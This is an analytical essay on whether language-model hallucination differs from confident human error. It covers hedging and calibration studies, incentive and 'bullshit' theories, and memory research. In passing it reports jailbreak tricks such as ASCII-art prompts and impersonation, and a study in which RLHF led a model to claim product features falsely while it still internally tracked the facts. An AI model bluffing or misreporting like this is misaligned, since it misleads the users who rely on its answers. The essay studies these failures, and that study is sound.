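# Whether Fluent Confabulation Is Distinctive to AI or Shared with Human Experts

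## The claim that AI errors come without warning, and how to test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large bodies of text to produce similar text. Some of what they produce reads well but is false. AI researchers call such a statement a hallucination, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes as a confident, plausible falsehood. These errors resemble human confabulation more than human hallucination. To confabulate is to produce a false statement, memory or reason that fills a gap, without intending to deceive. Many writers hold that AI errors are peculiar because the wording gives the reader no sign of them. Others reply that people, including trained specialists, also invent things and state them without any sign of doubt.

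Suppose a patient asks a doctor, and later a chatbot, whether two medicines are safe to take together. Both say yes without hedging, and both are wrong. The patient cannot tell the two errors apart, though they may have arisen differently. The doctor may have misremembered a table learned years ago, which would be confabulation. Or the doctor may have had no idea and preferred not to show it, which would be bluffing. Bluffing means speaking as if one knew while aware that one does not, or without caring whether one does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff on written exams by giving specific answers in which they have little confidence.

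Something like the patient's situation has happened. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes, and posted two fake studies of it online. Within weeks, Futurism reported, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how a user with sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids might have heard of it from ChatGPT. Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the fake studies as genuine in a journal paper, since retracted, according to the Nurse.org article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. It is unclear whether the researchers made this error independently, because they may have got the references from a chatbot. Neither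 the chatbots nor the researchers invented the disease, so this is confident error rather than confabulation.

### The argument from weirdness

Schneier and Sanders (2025) gave the best-known version of the claim that AI errors differ from human ones in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They begin with familiar features of human error. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. These mistakes cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make another, and they become more common when people are tired or distracted. People also tend to reveal their ignorance, and someone who makes calculus mistakes will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

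Institutions plan around these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers before boredom sets in, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. According to the essay, language models' errors are seemingly random across everything they can talk about, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The essay also claims that a model will be "just as confident" when it is completely wrong as when it is right. If so, safeguards that rely on human signs of trouble will miss many of these errors. UNU's *Strange errors and familiar flaws* repeats the argument almost point for point without new evidence, which suggests that people accept it readily.

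Schneier and Sanders concede that AI models resemble people in several ways. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce very different answers, as pollsters also find with people. Models lean towards familiar names, guessing "America" when the question concerns somewhere more obscure, which looks like the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. They recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the tricks that get them to break their rules are ordinary social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else or saying the request is a joke. Other tricks would not work on people. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols. Schneier and Sanders also accept that people sometimes make random, incomprehensible mistakes, but they argue that these are rare and often a sign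 of a more serious problem.

The essay bases its claim about people on "life experience" and includes no measurements. Its calculus example also favours the claim, because most people have no reputation to protect in calculus and lose nothing by admitting ignorance. Patients expect doctors to answer medical questions, and it is much less obvious whether specialists give the same warnings in their own field.

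### Amodei's remark

The most frequently quoted counterclaim came four months later. On 22 May 2025, at a press briefing during Anthropic's first developer conference, a TechCrunch reporter asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about hallucination. Amodei said that it depends on how one measures it, but "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", and added that they do so in more surprising ways. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes this wording from TechCrunch's report. *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Amodei was arguing that hallucination does not stand in the way of human-level AI.

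No measurement accompanied the remark, and the words "suspect" and "probably" mark it as a guess. Business Today mentions internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes, but it attributes this to a talk at VivaTech 2025, a Paris trade fair. The article is dated 26 May, before the fair's announced dates of 11 to 14 June (VivaTech, 2025). Until someone produces the tests, they should not count as evidence. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans*, which summarises the TechCrunch report, points to the underlying difficulty that most hallucination tests compare models with one another, not with people.

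The two positions conflict less than their use in debate suggests. Schneier and Sanders say outright that frequency is not what distinguishes AI mistakes from human ones. Amodei's guess is about frequency, and Amodei agrees with them that AI errors are strange. Separating three ways in which human and machine error could differ makes the dispute easier to resolve.

A difference of *kind* would be a process, or a type of error, that one side has and the other lacks. The typed-symbol trick is a candidate. Whether the same underlying process produces confabulated memories and hallucinated citations is also a question of kind, and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the essayist Scott Alexander have both written about it. A difference of *frequency* is a difference in the rate of confident falsehoods on matched tasks. The tasks need to be matched because we can't learn which side is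 more error-prone by comparing a model that answers obscure trivia from memory with a doctor who answers routine questions using a reference book.

*Scale* means how many people one source reaches. A doctor with a false belief about two medicines passes it on to their patients, while a widely used model may give the same false answer to everyone who asks. Suppose a doctor errs on 10% of 2,000 questions and a model errs on 1% of a million. The doctor gives 200 wrong answers and the model gives 10,000, even though its error rate is a tenth of the doctor's. It can therefore be reasonable to worry more about models even if they err less often.

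### Why good calibration can still give no warning

"As confident when wrong as when right" describes how confidence relates to accuracy, a relation psychologists split into parts that are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean stated confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5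 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Three imaginary advisers show how far these can come apart. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Adviser | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers | 54 | 6 | 0 | 0.79 |
| | 40% on the other 40 | 16 | 24 | | |
| C | 100% on the same 60 as B | 54 | 6 | 22 points | 0.79 |
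| | 80% on the same 40 as B | 16 | 24 | | |

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in finding the 30 errors. Adviser C is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 92% against an accuracy of 70%, yet a listener who learns to treat "80%" as a warning can find most of the errors. Real systems can resemble C. On a multiple-choice task that Steyvers and Peters use as an illustration, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, was overconfident and had an AUC of 0.778. Whether errors come with a warning depends on discrimination, so a finding of overconfidence, in doctors or in models, does not settle it by itself.

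### The test: how often a cue appears with wrong and right answers

An error cue is any sign, such as a hedge, a pause or a clumsy sentence, that appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Take some candidate sign and let *s* be the share of wrong answers that carry it and *f* the share of right answers that do. If *e* is the share of all answers that are wrong, the chance that an answer carrying the sign is wrong is

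*s·e* / (*s·e* + *f·*(1 − *e*)).

When *s* equals *f*, the expression reduces to *e* and the listener learns nothing from the sign, which is what "no warning" means. When *s* exceeds *f*, the sign carries some information, and more as the gap widens. For a sign that is either present or absent, the AUC is 0.5 plus half of (*s* − *f*). With adviser B, the sign is low confidence, which accompanies 24 of the 30 wrong answers (*s* = 80%) and 16 of the 70 right ones (*f* = 23%). An answer with the sign is wrong 60% of the time, and an answer without it is wrong 10% of the time. The same two shares also determine how many answers a reviewer has to check.

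The claim that AI errors are distinctive therefore requires evidence about both models and people. *s* and *f* must be equal or close for models, with a clear gap between them for people on comparable questions.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report both shares for models. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question both in full and with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" No one asked the models how sure they were, and raters coded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

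Taken literally, the claim that models sound exactly as sure when they are wrong is false for these five, which hedged more than twice as often on wrong answers as on correct ones. But hedging was still a poor cue in practice. About 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The raters' three-level scale of verbal certainty had an AUC of 0.56, not far from adviser A's. The models also rarely signalled when a question forced them to guess. When the subject was missing and a model answered anyway, only 27 of 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

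Of the five models, Gemma 4 31B hedged about 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super about 18%, so a single figure for "AI" hides considerable differences between models. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary systems and ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting. They also told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request for concision may well have reduced hedging.

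Schneier and Sanders also said that model errors do not cluster by topic, but the results here go against this. Models answered 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones incorrectly, with a gap of at least 21 points in every model. If a specialist question counts as the warning sign, those rates imply an *s* of roughly 57% and an *f* of roughly 34%. The topic of the question was a better warning than anything in the wording of the answer. This comparison somewhat overstates how useful topic is as a cue, since about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to trip people and models up. Still, Kalai and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these recur throughout their training text, but often make mistakes on details such as birthdays that may appear there only once, and knowing this gives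 a reader some idea of which answers to doubt.

The remaining part of the essay's claim, that models do not say "I don't know", has become outdated fastest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. To measure how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one anyway, it calculates a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, the lowest rate was 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times that. On the revised question set of autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the three lowest rates were 4%, 11% and 14%. The two sets of questions differ, so the figures do not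 measure a trend exactly, and the lowest rates describe the most cautious models rather than typical ones. Still, they show that some current models usually decline or hold back when they would otherwise be wrong. The benchmark reports no human score, so it is unknown how often a person would do the same on these questions.

*s* and *f* describe only the answers a source gives, so they leave out the warning an asker gets from "I don't know." A model could decline to answer nearly every question it is unsure of and still give no sign of trouble when it does answer wrongly.

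### Confidence offered and confidence asked for

Sadi and colleagues counted unprompted hedges. In many other studies, researchers instead ask the source to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The two measures can differ for the same source. The doctor, for example, might say "yes, that's fine" but, if pressed, put it at 75%. Requested ratings therefore show what a source can report about its own reliability, but an ordinary listener who doesn't ask for one hears only the unprompted wording.

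Researchers can gauge a model's confidence in ways they cannot with people, by taking the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers or by asking the same question many times and seeing whether the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find these probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the confidence models state when asked as often poorly calibrated and as performing worse than these internal signals. So a model can contain usable information about its own errors that does not appear in its text.

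Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if they use them differently from people. If a model regularly said "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, for example, a reader could learn to allow for that. They told 13 models to hedge when unsure, on 11 sets of questions, and estimated the confidence behind each sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many contradicted it. Different hedges reflected similar levels of confidence, and the level behind a given hedge varied from task to task. For most models, the expressions kept roughly the same order of confidence across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when unhedged sentences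 were left out. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedged, but much less from which hedge it used.

Researchers have mostly studied hedging, stated confidence and refusals separately, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes, and often on few models. This makes it easy to compare different kinds of confidence by mistake. For example, the percentage a doctor gives a psychologist after some thought shows little about how confident the doctor sounds to patients, and it is a poor standard for judging the tone of a chatbot that nobody asked how confident it was. A fair comparison uses the same questions and the same form of confidence for human experts and AI, and measures *s* and *f* for both.

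## Theories of why people and language models state falsehoods fluently

Whether a wrong answer sounds different from a right one depends partly on how it was produced. If a speaker produces truths and falsehoods by the same process and feels equally sure of both, listeners can't tell them apart by the wording. If the speaker can tell a guess from a memory, they can warn the listener, and whether they do depends on what they gain or lose by it. The main theories of fluent error disagree about whether speakers can tell the difference and what incentive they have to disclose it, and most of these theories apply to people as well as to models.

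### Reconstruction

Geoffrey Hinton attributes confabulation in both people and language models to how they remember. On his view, a neural network stores weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and generates each answer from them instead of retrieving a saved file. People also have no stored files to retrieve, and remember by rebuilding something plausible from the traces of experience, as John Dean, a White House lawyer, apparently did when testifying about Watergate. In a talk in Toronto, Hinton called models' confabulations "exactly what people do", according to a transcript in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* (Marcus, 2024), a hostile critique of his argument.

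Memory research supports the human half of the claim. Ciara Greene, who has written a book on the subject, told Middlebrooks (2025) in an interview that memories are reconstructions, so people sometimes absorb misinformation or rebuild an event wrongly. If the same process produces true and false memories, they should sound much alike. The shares of wrong and right answers that carry a warning sign, *s* and *f*, should then be close for people as well as for models. A person may still notice that one memory is fainter than another, but the theory does not predict how often they will say so.

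Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, replied that human errors are very different because people rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT had stated, with no evidence, that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. Marcus said he had never met anyone who invented something so outlandish, except as a joke. He also cited a general lesson from cognitive psychology that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so similar errors do not show that brains and neural networks work alike.

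The general lesson is right, and Hinton's remark offers no evidence about mechanism to counter it. The claim about wholesale invention is weaker, because it rests on one person's acquaintances and Marcus exempts disorders such as schizophrenia. His example of human error is forgetting where one left the car keys, which involves no invention. Split-brain patients do invent reasons, as do people whom experimenters trick into defending a choice they never made. Marcus's guess about the chicken is that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. That guess helps Hinton a little, because people also attach details to the wrong person.

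Marcus does correct Hinton on one factual point. Hinton said that networks cannot paste together text they have read because they store none, but ChatGPT has reproduced long passages of New York Times articles from short prompts, so reconstruction can evidently be almost perfect for some material. In a shorter post, *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus adds that models never check facts and have no reliable process of reasoning. That is no longer true of all models. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

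Reconstruction also suggests that false answers may read more like stories, since someone who fills a gap with a story may produce a better one than someone who sticks to what they know. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) used a classifier trained on Reddit posts to score how much replies in three collections of dialogues read like a narrative, from 0 to 1. Replies labelled as hallucinated averaged 0.62 against 0.52 for truthful ones in a collection written by people, 0.66 against 0.56 in one that mixed human and model replies, and 0.66 against 0.64 in one where ChatGPT had written the false replies. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, their averages and spreads imply AUCs of about 0.65, 0.64 and 0.53. The score therefore helped modestly to identify false replies where people wrote them, but hardly at all where ChatGPT did. The collections also differ in other ways, including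 how their makers labelled the replies, so this is only weak evidence of a difference between people and models.

### Incentives

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one for each of the two stages of training a language model. They make no claim about human memory.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits its text well will produce some errors even if the text contains none. The proof links writing statements to marking them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this method marks a share *m* of the pile wrongly, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

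2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated at that threshold. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to make δ small too. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so the model cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct, and *m* is large. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar bound, and noted that later training reduces hallucination but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

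These results do not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program with a calculator and a database of answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots keep guessing after further training because developers try to do well on tests that reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could gain a point but not lose one.

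They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering improves the expected score only for someone whose chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Someone with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. Under ordinary marking, *t* is 0 and the same person should answer.

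OpenAI's figures for two of its models show that the scoring rule can affect which one ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, Kalai and colleagues report in a summary of their work. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often, more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

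For error cues, the theory predicts that speakers hedge when hedging is rewarded. When it isn't, *s* and *f* should both be low, regardless of what the speaker could have reported about its own uncertainty. Changing the rewards should restore hedging in both models and people.

Kalai and colleagues think that people face similar rewards in exams but learn the value of admitting uncertainty elsewhere, in "the school of hard knocks". Some exams punish wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT, but the penalties can be mild. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten sets zoology exams that give 1 point for a right answer and deduct 0.3 for a wrong one. By the formula above, a student should answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 23%, a much lower threshold than a patient would want from a doctor.

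Professionals face larger penalties for wrong answers, but they often escape them. Suppose a doctor gains 1 point of reputation for a right answer and loses 3 for a wrong one. The doctor should then stay quiet when less than 75% confident. If patients trace only one error in ten back to the doctor, the expected loss from a wrong answer drops to 0.3 points and the threshold to 23%, as in the zoology exam. If saying "I don't know" also loses the doctor 0.3 points, the threshold falls to zero, and guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that specialists are more likely to warn that they are unsure in jobs where mistakes come to light quickly and clients forgive ignorance.

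Listeners often reward confidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. This preference also influences language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models learn to supply them. A chatbot and a consultant may therefore both sound sure because their audiences like it. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* raised the possibility that the chatbot's bluffing was all too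 human, since people in conversation seldom admit ignorance either.

### Missing shame

Scott Alexander's essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same comparison with exams but asks why people don't guess more. Alexander used to guess on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "John Smith" when asked who negotiated a treaty, although the name had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and a blank had none. Most students would be even less likely to invent a whole essay with a made-up historian as its source. Alexander's answer is that they would be embarrassed to, and that models write the essay because they feel no embarrassment.

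Under the scoring rule, shame acts as a private penalty for wrong answers, and even a very small penalty can deter absurd guesses. Writing "John Smith" stops being worthwhile once a wrong answer loses more than about a ten-thousandth of a mark. Deterring a guess with a 40% chance of being right takes a much larger penalty. Another of the blog's readers remembered fellow students who filled term papers with guesses and generalities and usually passed, because the papers were tidy and made enough roughly correct points. The theory thus predicts that people will leave out the wild inventions that models produce but will bluff freely when the bluff is plausible. Specialists' guesses in their own field usually are plausible, so their listeners might get little warning from shame.

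The essay's statement that during training "guessing incorrectly isn't punished" is false for pretraining, as several readers pointed out. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose it has to complete "was born on" for someone whose birthday it cannot know. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. Putting 90% on one date and sharing the rest among the others gives an average loss of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favors probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty over a confident guess, and Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning.

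However, pretraining does not teach the model to say "I don't know". In the texts it imitates, a date nearly always follows "was born on". When the model has to write something, it picks one date, and the reader sees "7 March" but not the other 364 possibilities. Alexander's conclusion that models guess shamelessly can still hold, but this correction attributes the missing warning to the way the model produces text and to the later grading.

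The other step is the claim that the model "knows what it's doing". Alexander's evidence is that internal features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates, so it fails a kind of lie-detector test. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large exception. It separates hallucinations based on little learned information from those that follow a strong but misleading association, as answering "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital would. The paper argues that when a model relies on such an association, its internal processing resembles that of correct recall, so a detector that reads internal features has little basis for telling the two apart.

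Even when a model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, saying it "knows" which are false may be too strong. One of Alexander's readers cited two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which brain activity differed between true and false memories although people endorsed both. Nobody would say these people knew which memories were false. Alexander also concedes that a hallucinating model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide. Any deception would have to be about how good the guess is. The evidence so far supports calling some hallucinations bluffs, but not all.

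### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who pays no attention to it. Bullshit need not be false. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshitters hide what they are up to. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the town is wonderful because of its people, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

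Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They separate "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. A model without intentions cannot produce hard bullshit, but they argue that it produces soft bullshit whenever it writes, because a model with no attitudes is indifferent to truth.

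Fisher objects that this is too quick. The wind does not say "shhh" when it makes that sound, because it is not a speaker, and models may not be speakers either if they have no intentions. Fisher therefore drops mental states from the definition and proposes "mindless bullshitting", which means answering a factual question with content that has not been checked for truth in any way. A model can avoid this by looking things up or testing its draft first, even if the sources are poor and the answer turns out to be wrong. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, and it invented several paragraphs of detail, including the photographers. A month later it answered the same question by saying that no such incident was on record. Other users could still get false stories from similar prompts, so the episode shows only that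 the behaviour can vary. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, published in Times Higher Education, Andrew Routledge objects to the label on other grounds, asking for concepts that identify particular faults in AI output instead of a blanket moral judgement.

The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged more often when they were wrong, which contradicts a strict version of the indifference theory. If nothing in the process responded to truth, hedges would be as likely on right answers as on wrong ones. The models' wording therefore had at least a statistical connection to accuracy. A weaker claim remains, that training can loosen the connection between a model's internal probabilities and what it writes, and researchers can test this directly.

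In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the Bullshit Index, which measures how unrelated a model's claims are to its beliefs. They estimated the model's belief in a statement from the probability it gave to "true" in a multiple-choice format, then correlated this with whether the model asserted the statement in free writing. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation. It is near 0 for an honest model and also for one that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes, since the claims of both depend on their beliefs. It is near 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

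In one experiment, a model advised shoppers choosing among three products. Its instructions stated that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, stated that the product lacked it, or gave no information either way. When Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, had no information, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. With the three situations equally common, the share of positive claims that the model's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. Estimates based on multiple-choice questions suggested that the model still tracked the facts as well as before but had stopped reporting them.

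This is fairly literally bluffing, but it came from a reward that the researchers chose. *The Polite Liar* (2025) generalises too far from such cases when it says that RLHF rewards satisfaction and gives truth no weight. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including repeated conspiracy theories, and raters who check facts will reward accurate answers. A salesperson on commission also has reasons to say that the television has the right sockets, whether or not it does, so indifference to truth looks more like a response to certain rewards than a property of language models.

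### No access to the world

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc maintain that people and language models differ in kind. They coined "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim. They argue that people form judgements through contact with the world, which gives them feedback, whereas models learn which words follow which. In their view, nothing inside a model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, because both are just likely text. They also say that models entirely lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, so a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only producing more text, not reporting uncertainty.

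Quattrociocchi's article for general readers, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), describes an imaginary doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never seen a body. It also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts to people, but their explanations drew on patterns in language, while people's referred to facts and past events. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people and models judge differently, because choice-blindness experiments show that people's explanations of their own judgements are a poor guide to how they reached them.

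The imaginary doctor is unsettling, but a real doctor has probably never watched the two medicines in the patient's question interact. They learned about it from a table, and a large part of any specialist's knowledge also comes from text. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make a broader version of this reply in *Beyond Epistemia*. They accept that models have no experience of the world and bear no responsibility for what they write. But they say the epistemia argument compares a person who has colleagues, instruments, records and institutions with a model cut off from its users and tools. The comparison is also too favourable to the person. People's confidence is often poorly calibrated, they often fail to suspend judgement, and their institutions catch many of the resulting errors through written records, replication and hostile review.

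Steyvers and Peters report that a model's internal probabilities consistently help to distinguish its true answers from its false ones. This contradicts the epistemia argument as stated, which implies that nothing inside a model differs between the two. Such a difference can arise without access to the world, because a model trained only on text can still pick up which facts are rare there. The claim that a model must always answer is also wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer half of its questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that declining is only another string of words, but that makes no difference to a listener if the model declines more often when it would have been wrong.

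Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry that readers who receive a finished answer will accept it without judging it, even when the answer is correct. That may well happen, but patients do the same when they accept a doctor's word.

### Hallucination, confabulation or guess

Proponents of each theory prefer their own name for the errors, and few defend "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that it has little to do with the human experience of perceiving something that isn't there, and Alexander dislikes it because it makes models sound mad. Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply that models have senses, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and psychiatrists already use it for the ordinary slips of healthy memory.

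Alexander's readers also disagreed about this. One thought that human confabulation protects a person's sense of having a coherent past, a need that models don't have. Another preferred "hallucination" because a model "believes" its false answers as much as its true ones. Researchers haven't settled on a usage either. Sui and colleagues cite work that uses "confabulation" for a mismatch between what a model writes and what its internal states represent as true. That is close to bluffing and nearly the opposite of the clinical meaning, in which the patient is unaware of the error.

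The choice of name matters partly because calling an error a bluff implies that the speaker had some sign it was wrong, while calling it a confabulation implies that the speaker had none. Both people and models appear to make some errors of each kind.

### Where the theories make different predictions

An experimenter can separate bluffs from confabulations by raising the penalty for wrong answers step by step. Someone who is bluffing can stop when the penalty gets high, whereas someone with a vivid false memory will keep stating it because they see no risk. The errors that disappear are therefore mostly bluffs, and those that remain at a high penalty are mostly confabulations. The incentive theory predicts that many errors will disappear, while the reconstruction theory predicts that many will remain. The experiment can use the same questions for people and models.

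The SimpleQA figures resemble a rough version of it, though they compare two different models rather than one model under two penalties. The error rate was 49 percentage points lower for gpt-5-thinking-mini than for o4-mini, while accuracy was only 2 points lower, which suggests that o4-mini could have avoided most of its errors by abstaining. However, the 26% of answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini still got wrong may include many that gave no internal sign of error.

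Internal measurements could settle how many errors of that sort there are. Alexander's account implies that a detector reading a model's internal states should recognise hallucinations in general, while Cheang and colleagues' account implies that it will catch the baseless ones and miss those that come from strong associations. Researchers could calculate the detector's AUC separately for each group and compare it with the AUC of the model's wording. If the detector's AUC is high and the wording's is low, the model has an internal signal of the error that its text doesn't convey, and better rewards might fix that. If both are low, changing the model's tone could not help, and readers would need an outside check.

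Hinton and Marcus disagree about how often healthy people invent specific facts outright without joking or lying, but neither gave a figure. The theory that shame keeps people from inventing facts predicts that they will invent more when nobody can trace the answer to them. If specialists still declined to guess when anonymous, shame could not be what stopped them.

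## Case reports and experiments on invented memories and reasons

Neurologists and psychologists have studied invented memories and reasons for decades. Their starkest cases are patients, including some with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. When asked about yesterday, a patient who has spent a month in the hospital may describe a day at the office. The patient isn't lying and may show no doubt. Someone who knows about the hospital stay can tell that the answer is false, but its tone doesn't reveal this.

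Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, link confabulation to a failure of monitoring. Something false comes to mind, and the checks that would normally reject it don't work. They plan to give people and language models parallel tasks with ambiguous or misleading cues to see whether both confabulate under the same conditions. There are no results yet.

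Split-brain patients invent reasons instead of memories. These patients have had the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, cut to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then picked out a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, which the left half had not seen. Asked to explain the choice, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

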